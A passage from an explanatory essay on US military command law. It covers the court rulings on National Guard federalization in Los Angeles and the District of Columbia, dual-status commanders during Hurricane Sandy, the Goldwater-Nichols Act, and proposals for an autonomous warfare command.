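The Supreme Court had not considered the rebellion trigger, because the government had not relied on it in Illinois. Sung and Miller defined a rebellion as "a violent, armed, organized, open and avowed uprising against the government as a whole". They accepted that there had been violence in Los Angeles, but said that sporadic attacks during protests against one policy did not meet this definition. They warned that the government's broader definitions would let a president call up troops against almost any resistance, including peaceful protest.

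Even so, the majority gave the President's judgment some deference. It asked whether his claim of rebellion fell "within a range of honest judgment" and found that it did not. The law professor Ilya Somin welcomed this limited deference in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles* (2026). Under the majority's test, a court would probably accept a president's claim of rebellion if an armed group had seized a federal building and called on others to overthrow the government.

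The majority could have decided the case on the statute alone, but it also found two breaches of the Constitution. The power to call forth the militia belongs to Congress, which has delegated part of it to the President on conditions. A president who ignores those conditions therefore takes a power that belongs to Congress and violates the state's rights under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states whatever the Constitution does not give to the federal government. Congress could still amend section 12406 to give presidents more freedom, but on this reasoning a president could not claim that freedom without such a change.

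*9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, describes the dispute over the government's attempt to drop its appeal. Courts ordinarily let a party withdraw, but the majority refused because the two sides had already argued the case in full and the judges had begun preparing their decision. The majority did not accuse the Justice Department of bad faith, but it was concerned that a party could abandon an appeal to avoid a binding precedent and then raise the same arguments in the next case. The panel did let the government drop a separate, less advanced appeal about extensions of the call-up.

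Judge Mark Bennett, also a Trump appointee, dissented from both decisions. He would have let the government withdraw, and he objected to a sweeping opinion on constitutional questions that could wait. His objection had some force because the troops had left Los Angeles months earlier. But letting the government withdraw would have left the panel's deferential June 2025 opinion as its main statement on how closely courts should examine a call-up, and judges had already used that opinion in Portland.

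The ruling binds federal courts only in the Ninth Circuit's western states. It concerns preliminary relief, so there has been no final judgment after a trial on the call-up. No rehearing or Supreme Court review had been reported by early November 2026.

### What a president can still do

These rulings restrict one statute. A president can still invoke the Insurrection Act, and the Illinois decision did not address the president's claimed power to protect federal property with regular troops. Kavanaugh predicted that the decision could lead presidents to use the regular military more and the Guard less, although the states had sued to keep soldiers off their streets.

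The federal government can also ask a friendly governor for Guard troops. Section 502(f) of Title 32 lets Guard members support missions "at the request of the President or Secretary of Defense", and the federal government pays. Courts have not settled how broadly to read "missions". A governor who agrees keeps command and can withdraw the troops, so the division of authority still works in that state, but it does little for residents who object to what their governor approved.

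Sending one state's troops into another state that does not want them is harder. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained the rules in *District of Columbia v. Trump* (2025). Once a president has lawfully federalized Guard members under Title 10, he can send them to any state without asking either governor. Guard members on state duty or under Title 32 can cross state lines only if both states agree, or through the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, under which states help each other after the receiving governor declares an emergency.

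The administration tried to call up the National Guard under Title 10 in October 2025. Judge Karin Immergut blocked the call-up of Oregon's Guard, and the government responded by sending federalized California troops to Portland. She blocked that deployment the next day, according to *Attorney General Bonta* (2025), a press release from the California Attorney General's Office. The call-up of Texas troops for Chicago also depended on section 12406, so the Texas governor's support would not have made it lawful if the statute's conditions were not met.

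### The District of Columbia

The District of Columbia has no governor, and its National Guard has answered to the President since Congress established it in 1889. The President appoints its commanding general and has delegated command to the Secretary of Defense, who passed it on to the Secretaries of the Army and the Air Force. The Home Rule Act of 1973 gave residents an elected mayor and council but no new authority over the Guard. In the District, the President can therefore command Guard members in Title 32 status, who elsewhere would be under a governor's command.

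Trump used this arrangement on 11 August 2025, when he mobilised the District's Guard to fight crime and asked governors for more troops. Nine states sent troops under agreements with the District's Guard, which let each governor decline missions that would weaken the state's own response to emergencies. The agreements left command with the sending state but gave the District's Guard "tactical control", meaning day-to-day direction of the work. The troops patrolled metro stations, parks and shopping streets.

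The District sued, and on 20 November Judge Jia Cobb ruled that the deployment was probably unlawful. She found that the local code lets the President call out the District's Guard against riots and similar violence when certain officials ask him to, and that no civil authority had asked for help with ordinary crime. She also found that section 502 did not authorise the Defense Department to bring in troops from other states. The requirement for a request is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because one of the officials who can make the request is the U.S. Marshal, a federal official.

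On 17 December the D.C. Circuit suspended her order while the appeal continued. The three judges thought that the President probably "possesses a unique power" to mobilise the Guard in the capital under section 502(f), and that the local code probably also authorised the use of the District's own Guard. They relied on the District's being a creation of Congress that lacks a state's sovereignty, so their reasoning gives little support to a president who wants to send consenting states' troops into a state that refuses them.

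Neither court decided whether the troops were enforcing the law in breach of the Posse Comitatus Act, or whether the federal government was in practice commanding the visiting units. These questions matter most for the statutory division of command, because if federal officials direct the patrols while nine governors are formally in command, the President has the control that Title 10 provides without the Act's restrictions on Title 10 forces.

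A different panel of the appeals court heard the case on 14 October 2026, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Appeals court judges question the government about Trump's DC National Guard deployment* (2026). Judge Cornelia Pillard asked the government's lawyer why the arrangement did not amount to federalization and therefore conflict with the Act. About 2,900 troops were still in the city, down from a summer peak of around 5,000. The Defense Department had extended their mission to January 2029, and the government had awarded a $292 million contract to house them in apartments. No report of a ruling had appeared by early November.

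## Dual-status commanders: one officer in two chains of command

After a large disaster, a governor's National Guard and the President's troops often work in the same area. Neither leader can give orders to the other's force, so two units may clear the same road while another road stays blocked. A dual-status commander leads both forces, taking orders from the governor for the Guard and from the President for the federal troops.

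### Katrina and the search for one commander

After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, declined a shared commander. She kept command of the state's National Guard, while active-duty troops answered to the President through their own officers. The U.S. Army War College's *Toward a Unified Military Response* (2015) recounts criticism that the military sent too many troops to some places and too few to others, and that help came late. Critics also blamed slow procedures and legal failures, so Katrina can't show how much harm the split command did by itself.

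Governors and federal officials then spent several years arguing over who should command in the next disaster. They had four models to choose from.

| Model | Who commands the Guard | Who commands federal troops | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | The governor | The President | Katrina, 2005 |
| Federal | The President, after federalization | The President | Los Angeles, 2025 |
| State | The governor | The governor | None: no law allows it |
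| Dual-status | The governor, through a shared officer | The President, through the same officer | New York, 2012 |

Between 2006 and 2010 the Defense Department and the states repeatedly failed to agree on legislation. In 2010 the department and the Council of Governors, which represented the states, settled on the dual-status model. Congress endorsed it in the defence authorisation act for 2012.

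### Two consents

The legal obstacle was a rule that relieves Guard members of state duty once federal duty begins. In November 2003, Congress made an exception for officers, now in section 325 of Title 32 of the U.S. Code. A Guard officer on federal duty keeps his state position if the President authorises him to serve in both roles and his governor consents. The exception at first covered only officers commanding a Guard unit. In 2008, Congress dropped that condition and let the President and the governor agree in advance on who would take over command of a unit.

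Section 315 offers regular officers a second route to dual status. The Army or Air Force assigns an officer to work with a state's Guard, and the President permits him to accept a Guard commission while he keeps his regular one. The President can end the Guard commission at will. Section 315 does not mention the governor's consent, but the Constitution leaves the appointment of militia officers to the states. Regular officers rarely become dual-status commanders, partly because they need this extra commission.

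In 2011 President Barack Obama delegated his part in both procedures to the Secretary of Defense. A governor who wants a dual-status commander therefore normally deals with the Pentagon.

The 2012 act provides that a dual-status commander "should be the usual and customary command and control arrangement" when federal forces and the National Guard both support civil authorities at home. The word "should" leaves a governor room to refuse. Some governors chose not to appoint one in a national earthquake exercise in May 2011, seven months before the act became law. Under the act, federal authorities appoint the officer to command federal forces, and state authorities appoint the same officer to command the Guard. According to the U.S. Code, the act also preserves the power of the President, the Secretary and the governor to direct the forces under their own command.

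The two chains have to stay separate because merging them under the President would federalize the Guard, while merging them under the governor would put a state official in command of part of the United States Army.

### One supply mission, ordered twice

Suppose a storm leaves a neighbourhood without food or drinking water. The city asks the state for help, and the governor gives the job to the adjutant general, who passes it to the dual-status commander. Acting as a state officer, the commander orders a Guard transport company to open a supply point. His Guard staff plan the mission under state law.

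A Guard driver who disobeys can face a state court-martial. Federal law gives these courts the same structure and procedures as Army courts, but state law sets the punishments.

The next neighbourhood needs the same supplies, but its roads are under water and the state has run out of pumps. The state asks the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for help, and FEMA asks the Defense Department. The department considers whether the mission is legal and appropriate, whether it might involve lethal force, how much it would cost, how risky it would be, and how it would affect readiness for other work. If the department approves, Northern Command, the combatant command responsible for most of the country, can place active-duty engineers under the same dual-status commander.

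Acting now as a federal officer, he orders the engineers to pump out the road and bring in the supplies. Federal staff officers handle the order, and an engineer who disobeys it faces a federal court-martial. The Posse Comitatus Act also binds the engineers, so if the crowd at the supply point turns violent, they would generally have to leave crowd control to the Guard or the police.

A dual-status commander can plan both deliveries together, so that the pumps arrive before the trucks and nobody sends two convoys to the same street. But the commander cannot use the governor's order to direct the federal engineers, or the President's order to direct the Guard.

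### When the President and the governor disagree

Most disagreements would concern only one of the two forces. If the governor wants the engineers at a hospital and the Secretary of Defense wants them in a subway tunnel, they go to the tunnel because they are federal troops. The commander can still send Guard soldiers to the hospital. If the governor then orders the Guard home, the commander has to send them, even if his federal superiors think the work is unfinished.

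A conflict is harder to resolve when both orders require the same thing, such as the only open bridge or the commander's own presence. Neither superior outranks the other for this purpose, and the statutes contain no rule for deciding whose order prevails. The commander has to tell both superiors about the conflict and let them settle it. He would also need legal advice from each side. The U.S. Army War College recommended considering two lawyers for his staff, one who knows the law on federal troops and one who knows the law on the Guard.

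If the two leaders still can't agree, either of them can probably end the arrangement, since section 325 requires both the President's authorisation and the governor's consent. If the governor withdrew consent while a Guard officer was on federal duty, the ordinary rule would relieve that officer of his state duties, and the governor would have to find somebody else to command the Guard. This gives both leaders a reason to compromise during an emergency, but it could also leave the Guard without its commander in the middle of one.

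### From planned events to Hurricane Sandy

Early uses of dual-status commanders included the 2004 G8 summit in Georgia and the two parties' national conventions later that summer. By 2013 the Pentagon had authorised such commanders for 23 major events. Many people regarded the early uses as successes, but they were a poor test of how the arrangement would work in a sudden disaster, because planners knew the date and place of each event well in advance and had time to decide which force would do what.

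Hurricane Sandy came ashore in New Jersey on 29 October 2012 and flooded large parts of New York City. Governor Andrew Cuomo asked for a dual-status commander, and Brigadier General Michael Swezey took the post. At their peak, Guard forces in the New York area numbered more than 4,000. Their work included setting up supply points, searching for survivors and helping residents evacuate.

On the morning of 3 November, Swezey took control of federal troops as well, the first time a dual-status commander had done so in an unplanned emergency. The troops formed Task Force Pump, built around an engineer battalion from Kentucky, and pumped water out of subways and buildings. Both of Swezey's chains of command supported his request, and this part of the operation went well.

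On 4 November, Marines from the USS Wasp landed on Staten Island and began helping residents. Swezey had not asked for them and learned of the landing long after it happened. When he called his superiors, none of the generals in either chain knew who had authorised it. Later reviews and interviews suggest that an official of the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey had contacted Marine Corps headquarters directly. The Marines' top officer had told the unit to go ashore and "do good".

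Swezey wanted the Marines to stop work and return to their ship, because federal troops were operating in New York without the governor's request or approval. Northern Command halted all federal activity that Swezey did not know about. The next day the generals agreed that the Marines would answer to him when ashore and to a naval commander when aboard. The Marines went back to work, and residents welcomed them.

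Federal leaders had encouraged this kind of improvisation. A week before a presidential election, Obama had publicly promised not to tolerate red tape. On 2 November, Northern Command told units to "get missions" without waiting for the forms and to "clean up paperwork later". Some federal commanders had never heard of a dual-status commander and offered their troops to other headquarters instead.

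Troops could also operate outside Swezey's command under a Pentagon rule called "immediate response authority", because military doctrine did not put troops using it under the dual-status commander. The rule lets a military commander answer a civil official's request for urgent help without waiting for approval from above, normally for up to 72 hours. When Swezey's staff found an Army Reserve unit on Staten Island, the unit said it was using the rule. It had to leave because its 72 hours had run out. Whether the rule also covered the Marines is still disputed. They landed six days after the storm, and many of those involved thought nothing on Staten Island was urgent enough by then.

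Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found related problems. GAO's *Civil Support* (2013) cites the Defense Department's own after-action reports, which found that the federal command structure was unclear, that commanders lost track of what troops were doing, and that units carried out missions without proper approval. Even the basic facts about the structure are uncertain:

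- Some officers believed that Major General Jeff Mathis, who coordinated federal troops across New York and New Jersey, was Swezey's superior. Others believed that he had no authority over Swezey.
- The War College's account has Swezey reporting to Northern Command through its Army headquarters, while GAO describes dual-status commanders as working directly under Northern Command.
- Six states had permission to use a dual-status commander. The War College says that only New York and New Jersey activated one, but GAO says that commanders served in all six.

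Sandy also exposed a limit in the design. A dual-status commander has no authority over the Guard of a state that has not appointed him, so a storm that hits six states may need six commanders. If they all request the only spare pumping unit, Northern Command has to decide who gets it, but officials told GAO it was unclear how the Pentagon would rank competing requests. The 2011 earthquake exercise, which covered eight states, had revealed the same problem. In 2012 GAO had also found no specific criteria for when and how a governor and the Secretary of Defense should appoint a commander. The Pentagon accepted GAO's 2013 recommendation to define a command structure for disasters that cross state lines.

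In its own account, the Air National Guard conceded that this first use "wasn't flawless" but maintained that "the concept works". It also reported that the military helped to distribute six million meals and 8.1 million gallons of fuel with the Defense Logistics Agency. Those figures are weak evidence for the dual-status model, because Swezey did not command that agency. The quick settlement over the Marines is better evidence, because without a shared commander Cuomo would have had nobody on the ground who could take charge of them.

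Most of the trouble in New York arose within the federal chain, between the Marine Corps, Northern Command and the officers under it, so Sandy tested whether federal units would respect the arrangement. Because Cuomo and Obama both wanted help to arrive quickly, the storm hardly tested what a commander does when his two superiors want opposite things.

### Two loyalties

Some defence officials told the War College's researchers that having a dual-status commander violates the Constitution because it blurs the line between state and federal power. Defenders answer that the President and the governor must both consent, and that each still commands only his own force. This is a good answer, because the President keeps command of federal troops whether he chooses a Guard officer or a regular officer to lead them.

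Consent does less to settle the practical worry about divided loyalty. Most dual-status commanders are Guard officers who report to an adjutant general, whom the governor appoints in most states. During the response to Hurricane Sandy, some officers believed that asking for federal troops before borrowing Guard troops from other states would make the Guard look incompetent, which could strain the commander's relations with the adjutant general. Swezey, the commander, was also under federal pressure to find work for troops already waiting nearby. Even if he followed every rule about separate orders, he could still have to disappoint one of his superiors when he decided which force to use.

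The safeguard of consent is weakest in the District of Columbia. Section 325 gives the governor's role there to the commanding general of the District's Guard, whom the President appoints, so the President's side in effect both authorises the arrangement and consents to it.

The model also depends on the President and the governor wanting troops in the same place. In Los Angeles in 2025, a shared commander would have needed the consent of Governor Newsom, who opposed the deployment. Federalizing the California National Guard removed the state chain of command.

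## The Goldwater-Nichols Act: those who supply forces and those who command them

Under the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, the services are force providers, which prepare troops for the combatant commanders to use. Congress made this division after command failures in three operations between 1980 and 1983. When the Marine Corps commandant told Marines to go ashore on Staten Island after Hurricane Sandy, he was giving a kind of order that federal law normally leaves to combatant commanders.

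### Iran, Beirut and Grenada

In April 1980 President Jimmy Carter sent a force to rescue more than 50 American hostages in Tehran. It combined Army commandos, Air Force transport planes, and Navy helicopters flown mostly by Marine pilots. The mission needed six working helicopters at a refuelling site in the desert, but only five were fit to go on. Carter agreed to call it off. As the force was leaving, a helicopter hit a transport plane and eight men died.

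Admiral James Holloway, a retired head of the Navy, led the official review. His group found that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had built the task force from nothing to keep the mission secret. Its parts had trained separately and never rehearsed the whole operation together. Below the task force commander, some people were unsure who answered to whom. At the refuelling site, pilots questioned instructions because they did not recognise the men giving them. But a clearer chain of command might not have saved the mission, because dust and mechanical trouble had stopped the helicopters. Holloway's group thought that planners should have sent at least ten helicopters.

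On 23 October 1983, a truck bomb killed 241 American servicemen at the Marines' barracks in Beirut. Four headquarters stood between the Marine colonel on the ground and the Secretary of Defense: an amphibious task force offshore, the Sixth Fleet, the Navy's command for Europe, and European Command. A commission under Admiral Robert Long concluded that the commanders in this chain had not properly supervised the Marines' security and had tacitly approved the defences by leaving them unchanged. It also blamed the officers at the airport. President Ronald Reagan then took responsibility, which ended most talk of punishing anyone. Hamilton had warned that divided power conceals faults, and having so many supervisors had much the same effect.

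Two days after the bombing, American troops invaded Grenada. Vice Admiral Joseph Metcalf commanded from a ship. Marines were in the north of the island and Army troops in the south, and no single officer led the fighting on land. Some Army units could not reach Navy ships by radio. Navy aircraft attacked an Army brigade's command post by mistake and wounded 17 soldiers, one of whom later died. Norman Schwarzkopf, then an Army general on Metcalf's staff, recalled in his memoir *It Doesn't Take a Hero* (1992) that a Marine colonel refused to carry Army soldiers in his helicopters until Schwarzkopf threatened him with a court-martial.

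Of the three, Grenada is the best evidence for reform. The Americans had far more troops and firepower than their opponents, so most of their difficulties came from how the services worked together.

### The fight over reform

Congress had removed the service chiefs from the operational chain of command in 1958, but the Defense Department still passed orders through the Joint Chiefs, most of whom also ran a service. A regional commander led troops from all the services, but the officers under him depended on their own services for money and promotion. The Joint Chiefs advised the President as a committee and tended to offer only advice that every member could accept. General David Jones publicly called for change in 1982, while he was still their chairman.

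Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger resisted the reform, and Secretary of the Navy John Lehman warned that a powerful chairman and joint staff would resemble the old Prussian general staff and weaken civilian control. *Defense Organization: The Need for Change* (1985), a Senate staff study led by James Locher, argued instead that the services were so strong that neither the Secretary of Defense nor the commanders in the field could make them cooperate. The Senate passed its bill 95 to 0 in May 1986, and Reagan signed the final Act on 1 October.

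The Act also required most officers to serve a tour in a joint post, working with other services, before they could become a general or admiral. Before the Act, ambitious officers had good reason to avoid such jobs.

### The two chains in the statute

Section 162 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code sets the operational chain of command, which runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense to the combatant commander unless the President directs otherwise. The service secretaries and service chiefs are not in this chain.

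The service secretaries "shall assign specified forces" to the combatant commands as the Secretary of Defense directs, and those forces normally come under the combatant commander. Only the Secretary of Defense can authorise a transfer from one command to another, under procedures the President has approved.

The 1986 Act required the service secretaries to assign "all forces" to the combatant commands, except those doing the services' own work. In 2016 Congress changed "all forces" to "specified forces" and provided that any force not assigned to a command stays with its military department. In effect, this gave the Secretary of Defense a pool of troops that no commander can claim in advance.

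Under section 164, a combatant commander may organise assigned forces, employ them on missions, and give binding direction on operations, joint training and logistics. He may also suspend subordinates and convene courts-martial. The two chains overlap because he approves those parts of administration, support and discipline that his missions require. He answers to the Secretary of Defense for his command's preparedness, and the Secretary must ensure that the commander has enough authority over his forces.

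In the administrative chain, section 7013 gives the Secretary of the Army duties including recruiting, organising, supplying, equipping, training and maintaining the force. Section 8013 gives similar duties to the Secretary of the Navy, who is also responsible for the Marine Corps, and section 9013 does the same for the Secretary of the Air Force, who is also responsible for the Space Force.

Both chains meet in the Secretary of Defense. This makes Goldwater-Nichols a much weaker limit on a president than the division of the National Guard, where a governor answers to his own voters. Nobody in either federal chain has the right to refuse a lawful order from the President. The Act mainly stops a service from running its own war, and the Secretary enforces it from day to day. Congress can press him through budgets and hearings, but a court is unlikely to hear a dispute between, for example,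 the Army and European Command.

### What the Chairman may do

The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs gained more from the Act than anyone except the combatant commanders. Section 151 makes him, rather than the Joint Chiefs as a body, the principal military adviser to the President and the Secretary. The other chiefs can submit a different view, which he has to pass on. Under section 153 he helps with strategy and planning, and since 2016 he has also advised the Secretary on moving forces between commands.

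Section 152 ranks the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff above every other officer but forbids him to exercise military command over the Joint Chiefs or any of the armed forces. Section 163 lets the President route communications with the combatant commanders through him. The Secretary of Defense may also ask him to oversee their activities, but under the same section this "does not confer any command authority".

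### One air-defence battery

Suppose the head of Central Command, which covers the Middle East, wants to protect an air base from missiles. He asks for a Patriot battery, which is an Army unit with a radar, launchers and about 90 soldiers. His request describes the job and the dates but normally leaves others to choose which battery to send.

The Joint Staff, which works for the Chairman, checks whether the need is real and whether forces already in the region could meet it. The Army then looks for a battery. It may report that the best candidate came home four months ago and that sending it back would cancel its training and cut short its soldiers' time with their families. If the only ready battery is assigned to Indo-Pacific Command, that commander explains what he would lose. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who headed Indo-Pacific Command, told Congress in 2025 that moving one Patriot battalion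 to the Middle East had taken 73 flights by large cargo planes.

The Chairman makes a recommendation to the Secretary, who decides. If the Secretary approves, his order names the provider, the receiving command and the length of the loan. The battery then flies out, and authority over it passes to Central Command at the time and place set in the order.

Only some of that authority passes. Military doctrine separates four kinds, one of which confusingly has the same name as the organisations themselves.

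| Authority | What it covers | Who holds it over the borrowed battery |
|---|---|---|
| Combatant command | The full set of powers in section 164, including logistics; a combatant commander cannot delegate it | Indo-Pacific Command, if the battery is assigned there; no combatant commander, if the Army had kept it |
| Operational control | Organising the unit, giving it missions and employing it | Central Command, usually through its senior Army headquarters |
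| Tactical control | Directing the unit's movements for a particular task | Often the officer in charge of the region's air defence, who may be from the Air Force |
| Administrative control | Personnel, supply, maintenance, unit training and routine discipline | The Army |

An Air Force general may direct how an Army battery helps defend the base while the Army pays the battery's soldiers, promotes its captain and sends it spare parts. If the launchers keep breaking down, Central Command can complain, but the Army has to fix them and decide whether to buy better ones. When the loan ends, the battery goes home unless the Secretary extends the loan.

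Commanders do extend such loans, or ask to. The Army has to plan two or three years ahead for the next battery, while the commander has to plan for an attack that could come tonight.

### Why special operations and cyber are different

Congress made an exception within weeks of passing the Act. Senators Sam Nunn and William Cohen sponsored a law that created Special Operations Command, which began work in April 1987. It commands forces and also does much of what a service does.

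Their reasoning went back to the failed hostage rescue in Iran in 1980. The services gave special operations units low priority. They put off buying the aircraft those units needed, even when Congress had supplied the money, and an officer who stayed in special operations risked his career. A combatant commander who depended on the services for such forces would have kept getting only what they could spare.

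Section 167 gives the special operations commander his own budget and lets him train his forces, write their doctrine and buy equipment specific to their work. The services still supply the people and the standard equipment. The Army buys a helicopter, and Special Operations Command pays for the extra fuel tanks and radar that let it fly raids at night. On missions, the forces normally come under the commander of the region where they operate, rather than Special Operations Command. In 2016 Congress put a civilian, an assistant secretary of defense, into the administrative chain above the command, much as a service secretary stands above a service.

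Cyber Command is the second exception. In 2016, Congress required a separate combatant command for cyber operations, and the existing Cyber Command became one in May 2018. Each service had been recruiting and training its own cyber teams to its own standards, although the teams did the same work on the same networks. Since the 2024 budget year, the commander has controlled most of the money for those teams. The services still recruit the team members and have struggled to keep skilled people who could earn far more elsewhere. The commander also heads the National Security Agency, so some of his people work under intelligence authority, which has its own rules.

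In each exception, Congress joined the two roles because it thought the services would neglect a force if they alone supplied it. The drawback is that one officer can argue for a capability, buy it and then recommend its use, with fewer people in a position to disagree.

### Did it work?

The first large test came in 1991, when Schwarzkopf, by then head of Central Command, led the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. He commanded the forces of all the services and reported to Dick Cheney, the Secretary of Defense. An Air Force general, Charles Horner, planned most of the air campaign through a single daily order for Air Force, Navy, Marine and allied aircraft, an arrangement that had no equivalent in Grenada.

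The Act deserves only part of the credit that many people gave it for the six-week victory. Schwarzkopf had almost six months to prepare, with equipment from the spending of the 1980s, against an army that mostly stayed where it was. Some old problems also survived. The Navy's carriers could not receive Horner's daily order electronically, so aircraft had to fly copies out to them. In *The Generals' War* (1995), the journalist Michael Gordon and the retired Marine general Bernard Trainor argued that the Marine and Army attacks were badly coordinated and that this helped much of Iraq's Republican Guard to escape. Schwarzkopf had kept command of the land forces himself instead of appointing someone to do it full time.

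The Act did not prevent divided command in Afghanistan. Robert Gates, Secretary of Defense from 2006 to 2011, wrote in his memoir *Duty* (2014) that American forces there worked under a patchwork of commands for years. Marines and some special operations troops did not fully answer to the general running the war. Gates put them under that general's command only in 2010, nine years after the invasion and 24 years after the Act. He had the power to do this under the Act, but it could not ensure that an earlier Secretary would use that power.

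The evidence can't settle how much the Act improved results, because no one can know how these wars would have gone under the old law. The strongest argument for the Act is the narrower one that it clarified who is in charge. After Grenada, investigators had trouble working out who had commanded the land battle, whereas in the 1991 Gulf War it was clear who was in command.

### Asking for forces that somebody else pays for

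A combatant commander who borrows a battery from one of the services doesn't pay for its radar, recruits or years of training, so he has little reason to ask for less. The services cover those costs and must also keep forces ready for the next war, which may be under a different commander.

The usual example is from the summer of 2017, when two Navy destroyers based in Japan, the USS Fitzgerald and the USS John S. McCain, each collided with a merchant ship, and 17 sailors died. The Government Accountability Office told Congress that September that 37% of the warfare certifications of cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired. These certifications included basic seamanship. A review for the Secretary of the Navy concluded that demand for ships had exceeded supply for years, and that the Navy had given up training and maintenance time to meet that demand.

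This supports the complaint, but the Navy shares the blame. The commanders asked for ships, and the officers responsible for preparing those ships kept sending them with crews whose training had lapsed. The system depends on a force provider who is willing to tell the Secretary that a unit is not ready, but few officers want to do that in a service that prides itself on getting the job done.

Congress has given the commanders a small share of the budget process. Section 166 of the U.S. Code's *Combatant Commands* (2018) covers their budget proposals, and section 166a covers a fund they receive through the Chairman. Congress could also make them pay for the forces they borrow. A commander with a fixed allowance would think harder before asking for a third battery, but he might also go without one he needed, and the costs of a war rarely fit an annual budget. For now, the Secretary makes that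 trade-off, and he is at least responsible for both the current mission and the next one.

### An adviser with more influence than the law describes

The Chairman's legal position has changed little since 1986, but his practical influence has depended heavily on who held the job. Colin Powell, Chairman during the Gulf War, was a national figure who argued publicly against intervention in Bosnia in 1992. The historian Richard Kohn accused him of pushing military influence well beyond its proper place. Ten years later, Secretary Donald Rumsfeld planned the invasion of Iraq directly with the head of Central Command, and the Chairman, Richard Myers, played a much smaller part.

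The Act's design still makes a strong Chairman likely. He works near the President, while most combatant commanders are far away. He directs the Joint Staff, sees every request for forces, and often passes on the Secretary's orders. Officers who receive an order from the country's most senior general will seldom ask whether he or the Secretary issued it.

General Mark Milley tested that distinction in January 2021. *Peril* (2021), by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, reports that he told officers in the Pentagon's command centre to include him if anyone ordered a strike. Milley later told senators that he knew he was not in the chain of command but was part of the chain of communication. He was right about the law, and a requirement to consult him does not necessarily give him the power to refuse. But an adviser who insists on hearing an order before others act on it can delay it, and some of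 his supporters seemed to hope that he would.

Congress could put the Chairman in the operational chain and make him accountable for the influence he already has. But the President would lose an adviser who has no orders of his own to defend, and all civilian orders to forces in the field would pass through one officer. Lehman feared something similar in 1986.

President Trump dismissed Chairman Charles Q. Brown in February 2025 and chose Dan Caine, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, to replace him. The law requires a Chairman to have served as vice chairman, service chief or combatant commander, unless the President waives the rule in the national interest. Caine had held none of these posts, so Trump waived the rule, and the Senate confirmed Caine in April.

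### Fewer commands, or one more

Most of the proposed changes since then concern the commands. In December 2025 the Pentagon suggested cutting their number from 11 to 8, according to *Have You Even Heard of RASCOM?*, a Common Dreams article critical of the Senate's plan for a robotics command. Congress had already restricted spending on merging regional commands. The Senate's defence authorisation bill for 2027 would go further by requiring the President to establish six listed regional commands, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a summary by the legislation-tracking service PRIA. At present the President decides which commands exist.

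The Army has also changed how it divides supplying forces from using them. In December 2025 it merged Army Forces Command, which had prepared most of the Army's regular fighting units for use anywhere in the world, with Army North and Army South, which had served the commanders for North America and Latin America (Sampson, 2025, *Army stands up Western Hemisphere Command in major force restructure*). One headquarters now does both jobs, so its general could favour his own hemisphere when a commander elsewhere wants the same brigade, although the Secretary would still make the decision.

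A planned command for drones and robots may bring a bigger change. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities", MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reported. Like Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, it would combine the roles of supplying forces and commanding them. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*, these authorities would give it control over people, money and how the military buys equipment. The Pentagon hopes to open the command on 1 October 2027. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service would also set up its own component of it.

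The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a narrower bill in June, by 18 votes to 9 according to The Washington Times (2026). It would permit a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command. That command would have special powers to test equipment and limited powers to buy it, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026). PRIA puts the limit at $20 million per contract, which would pay for prototypes but not a fleet.

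Hegseth needs Congress more for the powers and the money than to create the command itself. In 2018 Trump created Space Command by memorandum, under the President's existing authority to establish combatant commands. The memorandum, which the U.S. Code reprints, also made the new command the "Joint Force Provider" for space operations forces. A Joint Force Provider finds and recommends forces for other commanders, but the title does not give it a service's power to recruit people or buy satellites.

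Whether drones deserve the same exception as commandos depends on whether the services are neglecting them. Hegseth argues that civilian leaders can supply urgency, but that lasting change has to be part of the command structure. Some evidence supports him. AP's *Hegseth confirms the US military will cut 20% of its generals and admirals* reports that a month before his speech, an Army unit in Europe that specialised in drone warfare had orders to become ordinary infantry again. But the services are showing much more interest in drones than they showed in special operations in 1980. The Air Force and the Navy are already developing drones to fly beside crewed fighters, and the Navy is working on an uncrewed tanker.

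Drones are also harder to separate from the rest of the force. Congress could give Special Operations Command the equipment "peculiar" to its work because commandos are a small and distinct group. If every infantry company carries drones, a command that buys and tests them will be involved in how the whole Army fights. The Air & Space Forces Association, which supports the Air Force, made a related objection in its *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision*, telling Congress that the Senate's version would greatly complicate the development, purchase and use of uncrewed systems in all the services. The association has an interest in keeping those programmes with the Air Force, but the overlap it describes is real.

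The Common Dreams article quotes Justin Logan of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who predicted that the Senate's version would act as "a sales team for robotics". He also thought another four-star headquarters conflicted with Hegseth's promise to cut a fifth of generals and admirals. All combatant commands press for more forces, as the Navy found in 2017. A command that could also buy equipment could create some of the demand for it.

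The start-up money was to come from a budget reconciliation bill, which can pass the Senate with a simple majority. In October, Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the bill's passage was in doubt. By mid-November Congress had not agreed on the defence authorisation bill either, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January and have promised to scrutinise the Pentagon's contracting closely, so Hegseth may have to ask a less friendly Congress for a command that can sign its own contracts.

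## Military operations and covert action: Title 10 and Title 50

On 2 May 2011, Navy SEALs flew into Pakistan and killed Osama bin Laden. The operational chain of command for such troops ordinarily runs through the Secretary of Defense, but for this raid it ran through Leon Panetta, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Panetta later told a television interviewer that the raid had been a "Title 50" operation, lawyers' shorthand for covert action. If President Obama had sent the same men through the Secretary of Defense, the raid would have been a Title 10 military operation, with different rules about who had to approve it and who in Congress had to be notified.

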